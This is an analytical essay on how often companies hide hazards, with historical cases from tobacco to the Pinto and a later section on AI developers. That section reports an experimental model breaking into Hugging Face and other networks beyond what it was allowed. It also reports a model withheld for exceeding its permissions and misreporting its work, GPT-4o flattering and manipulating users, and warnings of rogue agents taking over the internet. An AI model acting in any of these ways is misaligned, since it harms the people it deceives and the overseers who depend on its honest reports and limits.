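All these inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. In the table, 80% of remembered cases involve concealment in every row.

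| Chance that people remember a concealed hazard | Chance that they remember an open one | True rate of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 18% |
| 90% | 30% | 57% |
| 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 2% | 5% | 91% |

The first two rows differ only in whether people remember one open case in a hundred or one in twenty, but this changes the calculated true rate by a factor of more than four. Hardly anyone could say which figure is closer to the truth, because that would require counting the cases people have forgotten.

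The 80% figure is uncertain too. With the original chances of 90% and 5%, the true rate would be about 5% if half the remembered cases involved concealment, and 51% if 95% of them did. The count also depends on getting the history right. Someone who knows only the popular version of the leaded petrol story would count it as concealment of a danger to the public, although newspapers reported that danger at the time.

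### Concealment that works

The last row of the table describes the opposite bias. A hazard that a company hides successfully never becomes a scandal, so nobody counts it. Hazards that cause slow, common illnesses are especially easy to hide, because a doctor who sees one more patient with heart disease has no reason to suspect a particular product. Even the cigarette makers kept most of their papers private for forty years, until a theft and a series of lawsuits made them public.

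If most concealment succeeds, people may be less likely to remember a concealed hazard than an open one, in which case companies behave worse than the famous cases suggest. Correcting for selection therefore doesn't always make companies look better. Selection can exaggerate the rate of concealment as well as understate it, and the remembered cases alone can't show which effect is larger.

### Companies that spoke up early

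Some companies have disclosed a hazard or given up a product before anyone forced them to. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich told the federal government that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a very rare liver cancer. The men had worked with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. That year the government adopted an exposure limit of one part per million, down from 500.

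Goodrich's industry behaved less well. The historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner found that the American chemical makers' trade association had already learned of Italian experiments in which vinyl chloride gave animals the same cancer. The association had agreed to keep the results confidential, in an arrangement with the European companies that funded the experiments. A researcher counting cases would therefore have to decide whether to count vinyl chloride as disclosure, concealment or both.

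The household products company S.C. Johnson stopped using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled many aerosol sprays, while scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that they would, and S.C. Johnson announced in June 1975 that it would remove them from its sprays. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols about three years later.

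In 1975 DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were a hazard, much as Robert Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol fifty years earlier. Unlike Ethyl, DuPont eventually accepted that the condition had been met, and in 1988 it announced that it would phase out CFCs. By then governments had already agreed to cut production, and DuPont was developing substitutes.

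The difference between S.C. Johnson and DuPont may have had more to do with cost than character. S.C. Johnson bought CFCs and could use other propellants, whereas DuPont sold CFCs. General Motors also began to advocate unleaded petrol after it had sold its share of Ethyl and needed to protect its catalytic converters. If cost explains much of this behaviour, a single base rate for all companies would be a poor way to predict what any one of them will do, and it would be better to compare companies with similar amounts to lose.

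### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Three other well-known stories can be checked in the same way as those about the streetcar, tobacco and lead. The first is that the oil company Exxon knew decades ago that its products would heat the planet, and told the public otherwise. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested quantitatively whether Exxon knew this. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists for forecasts of global temperature, and found 16 forecasts in 12 of them. Seven of the 12 were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were published papers from 1985 to 2003.

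They then compared each forecast with the warming that followed, and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed (63%). Some documents contained several forecasts for different levels of emissions, and when Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table only once, ten of 12 passed (83%). The results fell between these figures when they adjusted for differences between actual emissions and what the scientists had assumed. On average, the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists.

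They also gave each forecast a "skill score", where 100% means a perfect match and zero means the forecast did no better than assuming no warming. The company's forecasts averaged 67%. The predictions that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Exxon's scientists gave a range of uncertainty about as narrow as that of outside researchers, and the range excluded the possibility that burning fossil fuels would cause no warming. This is better evidence that they knew about the warming than the accuracy of their forecasts, which could have been luck. Their managers received this information, and one of the graphs appeared in a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among them.

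The company's public statements were very different. A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In documents from 1979 to 1985, company scientists had estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000.

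Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much about global warming as academic and government scientists did. Their study doesn't show that the company had secret knowledge of the danger, since its scientists worked with academics and published much of what they found. The charge of manufacturing doubt therefore fits Exxon better than that of concealment. As with cigarettes and lung cancer, the main thing the public didn't know was that the company's own experts agreed with its critics.

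Two of the study's three authors, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, and a University of Miami record of the study lists the Rockefeller Family Fund among the study's funders. But their calculations are easy to check because the documents are in public archives, one of which ExxonMobil provided. The company also had a strong reason to release any internal forecast that predicted no warming, and Supran and colleagues found none.

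The accusation that Exxon knew about global warming and publicly cast doubt on it therefore holds up. The study did not measure how much the company's campaign delayed climate policy, so the popular claim that governments would have acted in the 1980s without it remains unproven.

Exxon can't stand for companies in general either. Supran and colleagues chose it partly because its climate research was well documented and because it had actively challenged climate science. They mention evidence that the coal industry, electric utilities, Shell, General Motors and Ford also knew about the risk of global warming decades ago. This suggests that such knowledge was common among companies that depended on fossil fuels, but it doesn't show how many of them misled the public.

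### Did the sugar industry shift the blame to fat?

The second story began in 2016, when Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz published a study of old sugar industry documents. The documents showed that the industry's research foundation had paid for a review of diet and heart disease by three Harvard nutritionists, who blamed fat rather than sugar. The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 without mentioning the funding. In the popular version, the industry bought the scientists and misdirected dietary advice for decades.

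Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, challenged this account in *Science* in 2018. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises their argument, which depends largely on the order of events. The Harvard group had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised people's cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry paid the group to review the literature after hearing about these findings.

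A sponsor that picks scientists who already agree with it doesn't need to corrupt them. Barnes and Bero could not rule out that this kind of selection explains the lopsided reviews of passive smoking. The dairy study also shows that these scientists were willing to publish a result that hurt a sponsor.

Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz replied in a 2018 letter, *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, that the Harvard group's record with other sponsors was beside the point. Their 2016 study had found that the reviewers judged the evidence against sugar more harshly than the evidence against fat. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that reviews at that time usually mixed published findings with the authors' opinions, and that scientists who already blamed fat would naturally have written such a review. Either the money or the reviewers' existing views could explain a double standard. Showing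 that the money caused it would require evidence that the review would have been different without the money, and Johns and Oppenheimer say that Kearns and her colleagues have none.

The two sides are closer on whether the review changed dietary policy. Kearns and colleagues wrote that they never concluded in their study that the review had "meaningfully shaped" policy. Johns and Oppenheimer pointed out that the same researchers had told journalists the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". The popular version seems to have come from these interviews rather than from the study. It also fits poorly with the dates, because the American Heart Association had advised people to eat less saturated fat before the review.

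Both sides have raised the issue of research funding, so their own funding is relevant. Johns said in *Science AMA Series* that he and Oppenheimer had no outside funding for their article and that the sugar industry contacted them only after it appeared. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) reports that Fredrick Stare, one of the three reviewers, had received money from the sugar industry since 1944. If so, the relationship began earlier than Johns and Oppenheimer's account suggests, though that would not change the result of the dairy study.

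There is good evidence that the sugar industry paid for the review and that the payment was not disclosed. According to Science News' *Sugar industry sought to sugarcoat causes of heart disease*, the Sugar Association acknowledged the deal and replied that disclosure was not the norm in the 1960s. The claim that the money changed the review is unproven, and there is even less support for the claim that it misdirected dietary advice for decades.

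A less famous episode is better evidence of concealment. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia and cancer*, examined animal research that the foundation had paid for. Preliminary results suggested that sugar raised levels of certain blood fats, which would have strengthened the case that it contributed to heart disease. In the 1970s the foundation stopped the funding and did not disclose the results.

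### The Pinto memo

In the third story, Ford calculated that letting people burn to death in its Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970, would be cheaper than fixing the fuel tank. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the accusation famous, and the *For Dummies* website repeats the calculation.

| | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify the cars | 11 million | $11 | $121 million |
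| Deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |

The last three rows add up to about $49.5 million, so Ford supposedly saved more than $70 million by leaving the cars as they were.

The figure of 11 million is suspicious because Ford built only about three million Pintos in total. The law professor Gary Schwartz explained the discrepancy in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), on which WardsAuto, a trade publication, later based a correction of its own. The memo estimated costs for cars sold in the United States by all manufacturers. It concerned fires after rollovers, whereas the Pinto's problem was fires after rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it in 1973 to persuade the federal traffic safety agency not to adopt a stricter rule on fuel leaks. The $200,000 value of a life came from the agency's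 own work and was not an estimate of what Ford would pay to settle a lawsuit.

The Pinto memo dates from about three years after engineers designed the car, so it can't record the reasoning behind the original design.

Schwartz also found that there were far fewer deaths than people believed. Federal investigators knew of 27 people who had died in Pintos that caught fire after a rear-end collision. A better fuel tank might not have saved all of them, since some might have died from the impact anyway.

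The charge that Ford knew about the weakness holds up better than the memo does. Mother Jones reported that crash tests before production had shown that a rear-end collision would rupture the fuel system. According to the law professor Richard Epstein, the same accusation was part of the bad publicity Ford faced before Indiana tried it for reckless homicide in 1980. The jury acquitted Ford, but the judge had excluded most of the evidence about tests of earlier Pintos, so the verdict doesn't show that the tests had gone well. To show what Ford knew, it is better to cite the crash tests than the memo.

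Several other small cars of the time had their fuel tanks in a similar position, and the Pinto's overall safety record was not unusual for its class. These similarities reflect badly on the rest of the industry, and the Pinto may be a fairly good example of what car makers considered acceptable in 1970 rather than of an extraordinary crime.

### Counting drug trials instead of scandals

Researchers can avoid the selection effect by choosing a large group of cases for a reason unrelated to how the companies behaved, and then counting how many involved wrongdoing. Medical research is well suited to this because most clinical trial reports state who paid for the trial.

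In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined earlier comparisons of drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. They did the review for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials.

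The Sydney Morning Herald's *Big pharma funding biases drug trials in favour of a sponsor's product* (2017) quotes the senior author, Lisa Bero, as saying that sponsored studies were about 30% more likely to favour the sponsor. This difference is relative, so if 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 78 of 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results about 17% less often, though only six papers had examined this.

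The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. But a sponsor can influence a study in ways these checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several possible ways, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they describe them. For example, a company could make its new drug look better by comparing it with a low dose of an old one, even if every number in the report were true.

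Part of the difference may be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. The review can't separate this effect from bias. It also couldn't estimate how much larger the reported benefits were in sponsored studies. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers had looked at this but reported their data too differently to combine.

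More recent evidence supports this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials that had industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Another selection effect probably makes both figures higher than they would be for trials in general, since successful new treatments attract more citations than failed ones.

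The Cochrane review also suggests that the tobacco industry was unusual. In Barnes and Bero's study of reviews on passive smoking, 94% of reviews by authors with industry ties found no harm, compared with 13% of the others. Authors with ties were about seven times as likely to reach the industry's conclusion, whereas sponsored drug and device studies in the Cochrane review were about 1.3 times as likely as other studies to favour the sponsor. Lisa Bero worked on both papers, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in the researchers' sympathies.

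However, the two studies examined different kinds of research. Someone writing a review article can choose which studies to emphasise, while a clinical trial follows a plan and produces numbers. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews that received money from the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry money. Four reviews are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the extreme figure for tobacco may be due partly to the kind of article studied and not only to the industry.

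This evidence shows that sponsors' influence on research is widespread in an ordinary, heavily regulated industry, and that in clinical trials it is usually much milder than one would expect from the passive smoking reviews. It does not measure how often companies conceal a hazard.

### How much fraud goes undetected?

The hidden cases are harder to count. "The only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught," the economist Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023). He and two colleagues estimated how much financial fraud goes uncaught by studying what happened when a large group of companies suddenly came under suspicion.

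Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to study corporate fraud. Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, including Enron, whose fraud came to light in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and these auditors, journalists and investors all had strong reason to look hard for problems. The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets.

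The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all their fraud. If both assumptions hold, any difference in the rate of discovery must come from fraud that normally stays hidden. Dividing the discovery rate among other companies by the rate among Andersen's former clients then gives the share of fraud that is normally detected.

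One example is restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. Dyck and colleagues left out simple clerical errors, and their figures imply that restatements exposed a misstatement at about 14.4% of former Andersen clients and 4.9% of other companies. The ratio of 4.9 to 14.4 is 0.34, so about a third of such misstatements normally come to light. For frauds that auditors exposed, the share was 29%. Dyck and colleagues combined the two measures into a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

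They then applied this estimate to fraud lawsuits by shareholders, leaving out Andersen's clients. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to such a lawsuit. If only a third of frauds come to light, the true figure is 3.4% ÷ 0.33, or about 10% (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). The same method suggests that 41% were misstating their accounts in some way, but many of the misstatements may have been trivial.

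The first assumption seems reasonable. On eight measures of fraud or the risk of it, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies before the collapse. The difference in discoveries also largely disappeared between 2004 and 2006, as expected if temporary scrutiny had caused it. The second assumption is almost certainly false, because even suspicious auditors miss some fraud, but this makes the estimate of fraud too low.

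Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high or too low. Auditors exposed only 21 of the frauds, and the figures imply that seven of those were at former Andersen clients, so a few more or fewer would have changed that result considerably. The detection rate for shareholder lawsuits was 47%, not 33%, and using it lowers the total from 10% to 7%. Dyck and colleagues prefer the lower rate because a new auditor would be unlikely to discover some of the conduct behind these lawsuits, such as price-fixing.

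They also use the word "fraud" loosely, as they acknowledge. The companies settled the lawsuits before any court decided whether they had meant to deceive anyone. The study period includes the end of a stock market boom, when fraud was more common, and mostly predates the effects of a 2002 law that tightened financial reporting. The estimate is about 15% for 2000 and 2001, but 7% for 2004 and early 2005.

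The victims of these frauds were mainly investors, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how often companies hide dangerous products. Inflated profits leave traces in accounts that an auditor must examine every year. Nobody routinely examines a company's private safety research in the same way, so hidden hazards could be harder to detect than false accounts. But injuries to customers may reveal a hazard that no auditor would notice.

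The Andersen result still helps show how much undetected cases might matter. In the example of the 1,100 companies, people remembered 90% of concealed hazards. If only a third of concealed hazards ever come to light, and people remember 90% of those, the chance of remembering a concealed hazard falls to 30% and the true rate of concealment rises from 18% to 40%. To replace these invented figures with a real estimate, researchers would need an event like Andersen's collapse that opened the product safety files of many companies at once, including companies nobody had suspected.

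## Do AI developers behave as the stories predict?

Nobody outside the AI developers has been able to search their safety files freely, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has begun to ask for some of them. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). For now, comparisons between AI developers and earlier industries must rely on company publications, allegations by former employees and plaintiffs, and public records of lobbying.

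If the tobacco, petrol and streetcar cases are a guide, AI developers will deny the risk in public, conceal evidence of harm, pay for favourable research, fight regulation, and buy up or shut out their rivals. Companies in almost every industry lobby against some rules, so lobbying by AI developers is only weak evidence that they fit this pattern. Proof that a developer had hidden evidence of a serious hazard would be much stronger, because an honest company wouldn't do that.

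### Warnings instead of denials

AI developers don't deny that their technology could be dangerous. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Tanglis and O'Grady note in *Generative Influence* (2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen.

Their warnings have since become more urgent. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that rogue AI agents (systems that act on their own) could take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours. In the Frank Statement of 1954, by contrast, cigarette makers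 told customers that their product was not injurious.

Two weeks before Amodei's essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies published an open letter. In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they predicted that AI would make cyberattacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other services "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. They called for more government money, wider access to AI systems that can defend networks, and for AI companies to fund and train defenders. But as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) points out, none committed to a deadline or a specific investment.

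Public Citizen's JB Branch called the letter hypocritical and attributed it to a public relations machine "working overtime". Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes his argument that a threat serious enough to need urgent government action also needs binding rules for the companies creating it. The letter proposes no such rules, and it recommends buying what many of its signatories sell. The warning could still be true, and Axios mentions a recent attack on American water systems in which the hackers apparently used AI to write their code.

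The letter also followed a recent embarrassment for its signatories. In July, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The letter doesn't mention the episode and describes AI companies mainly as a source of help.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, had a different suspicion about Amodei's essay. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Whether they slow down is a better test than arguing about their sincerity, because slowing down, unlike writing essays, costs money. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work. Anthropic went ahead with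 its share offering and was pitching it to investors by late October.

Companies find it harder to admit that their product has already hurt a particular person. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. In November, NBC News reported that the company had denied responsibility in court and blamed his "misuse" of the chatbot. Any company facing such a lawsuit would probably dispute the cause, so this is weak evidence of bad faith. But OpenAI's defense is more like the cigarette makers' conduct in court than Amodei's essay is like their advertisements.

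Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a similar dispute involving Anthropic. An unnamed source familiar with the Trump administration's thinking alleged that when Amazon reported a security concern, Anthropic at first dismissed it as "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had not refused to resolve it. Both sources had an interest in defending their side, so their accounts are weak evidence of how Anthropic behaved.

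### What former staff say

The best-documented complaint about secrecy concerns OpenAI's former exit agreements. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Vox, May 2024), Kelsey Piper reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their pay. Altman said he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and that it would change the documents. The company then released most former staff from the promise.

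These agreements could have silenced the people most likely to know of a hazard at OpenAI, though they don't show that the company had one to hide. The public could read Brown & Williamson's papers only after Merrell Williams stole them, and such a leak is less likely when a company pays its staff to stay quiet.

Staff have since spoken more freely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. He was accusing them of recklessness, which a company can commit openly.

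A more direct allegation of suppressed research came from OpenAI's economists. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two had left, and that people familiar with the matter said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was becoming an advocacy arm. OpenAI disputed this and said it had broadened its economic research. The allegation resembles the sugar foundation's decision to stop its animal research and keep the results to itself, but historians can check the sugar case against the foundation's own papers.

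### Allegations in court

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by calling harmful products safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes assisted with violence or suicide or failed to discourage it. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and of breaking a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

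The eight state lawsuits against OpenAI are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones, because the states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

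The complaints also contain less about concealment than one might expect. When the states accuse OpenAI of letting AI agents commit computer crimes, they cite the company's own admissions about Hugging Face. OpenAI can't be concealing what it has admitted, but it could still be deceiving customers if it advertises more safety than its own tests support. The appeal judges in the tobacco case applied the same principle to the industry's statements about passive smoking. The closest tobacco parallel would be the marketing of "light" cigarettes to worried smokers. For that parallel to hold, the states would have to prove what OpenAI's managers knew when they made their claims.

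Some private plaintiffs do say that the company knew. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits in California. In a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o "despite internal warnings" that it flattered and manipulated users. OpenAI has admitted something similar about a later update to the same model, which it withdrew within days in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because other tests and users' ratings looked good. OpenAI ignored a mild warning in that case, and we know about it because the company published it.

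The other official inquiries are at an earlier stage. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they test for harm to children. A coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by June 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that the company was cooperating. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states demanded more information about a model that had allegedly entered several computer networks, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

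The FTC's new inquiry could reveal the most. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes demands that run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Investigators could look for deception by comparing the marketing with the incident records. But companies usually hand over such material in confidence, so the public may see it only if the FTC brings a case. The choice of targets may also be partly political. The FTC says staff from other companies must testify too, but it has named only Anthropic, which had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

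### Bad news that the companies published

AI developers publish a good deal of information that the cigarette makers would have kept secret. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Plaintiffs could use that figure, even though OpenAI didn't claim that ChatGPT had caused the users' distress and published the figure alongside evidence that a new model handled such conversations better.

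Anthropic has reported that criminals and North Korea used its model Claude in their schemes. According to CBS News, it also disclosed that hackers, probably backed by China, had used Claude to spy on governments and companies. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that some of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. This result is more credible than a company's report on itself because a competitor has no reason to hide it.

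A company can disclose some bad news and still conceal worse. American cigarette makers told smokers how much tar a machine measured in each brand but kept quiet about how people really smoked.

OpenAI's treatment of one model is more persuasive because the company gave something up. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, after its researchers raised safety concerns (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the story the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

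Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. These tested whether a model stays within its permissions and whether it accurately reports what it has done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI withheld the model and kept its laboratory open, unlike Philip Morris, which closed Victor DeNoble's laboratory and went on selling cigarettes after his experiments showed that rats would press a lever for nicotine.

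OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons for its decision. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product for business customers, so caution may also have been profitable, as it was when General Motors turned to unleaded petrol. OpenAI was also under investigation, and Altman had publicly endorsed a slower pace two weeks earlier. The delay was short. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

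### Who may publish what the evaluators find?

In his September essay, Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both companies had begun providing this access by mid-November.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving this access to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require "narrow" redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove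 confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms are much better than those the Bureau of Mines had when it tested leaded petrol under a contract that required it to submit its papers to Ethyl for "approval". They are worse than those of a government inspector, who doesn't need the company's consent to be there. How well they work in practice will depend on the redactions. A company has legitimate secrets, such as how it trains a model or how someone might defeat its safeguards, and an embarrassing test result can involve either. The power to redact would be hard to misuse if evaluators could at least say that something was missing and roughly what it concerned. It would also be a good sign if they published something that clearly hurt the company they were evaluating.

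### Paying for research

AI developers fund a lot of academic research and carry out much of the research on their own models. In 10 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted for their 2024 study, experts named influence over academics as one way the industry shapes policy. These answers show what well-informed people suspected, but not how often money changed a result.

The clearest case of undisclosed funding involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems for testing AI models. The research group Epoch AI built it with OpenAI's money, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. The funding became public in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch AI later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that OpenAI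 had agreed not to train models on the problems. As with the Harvard sugar review, readers lacked a fact they needed to judge the result, but here the result concerned the model's capability rather than its harmfulness.

Companies can also choose which results to show. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score makes a model look better than it is, even if every score is accurate. Drug companies can create the same effect by choosing which trial results to report.

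Neither case is manufactured doubt, because neither OpenAI nor Meta was attacking a well-supported finding about harm. The strongest accusation of manufactured doubt still concerns Meta's social networks, which Cailin O'Connor wrote about. To find out whether money biases research on AI safety, someone could repeat Barnes and Bero's comparison using review articles on one disputed question about AI, such as whether chatbots worsen mental illness.

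### Lobbyists, elections and bills

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly. Tanglis and O'Grady searched federal disclosures and found 3,570 lobbyists who had worked on AI issues at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 group made up 26% of all federal lobbyists. Corporate clients accounted for 82% of the hirings, and unions, universities, campaign groups and other clients for the rest.

Much of this lobbying has little to do with AI developers. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted work on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and their list of the biggest clients includes Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Google had 45. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top 31. The totals would count a lobbyist who asked for stricter rules the same as one who asked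 for none, so they can't support the report's claim that lobbyists have "effectively throttled" federal regulation.

There is a similar gap in lobbying spending between old and new companies. By their own disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million across all its interests.

The sums in electoral politics are larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI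 safeguards. The AI industry now funds both sides, with much more of the money going to oppose strict rules.

Developers have also taken different positions on particular measures. Most of the positions in the table come from the companies' own letters and public statements. The Financial Times reported Meta's lobbying on state laws, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the challenge to Colorado's law, which the US Justice Department has joined.

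| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Musk or his company xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that the governor vetoed | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Opposed it | Musk supported it |
| The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signed | Signed | Refused to sign | Signed only the chapter on safety |
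| State AI laws in general | Opposed a ten-year federal ban on them | Asked the federal government to override them | Lobbied for the ban | Sued to block Colorado's law |

In September 2025 Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI had asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they followed similar federal or European rules. Anthropic already published such plans, so the law required little new work from it while holding competitors to the same requirements. This fits George Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation that benefits them. But requiring all large developers to publish safety plans can serve the public even if it also benefits one of them.

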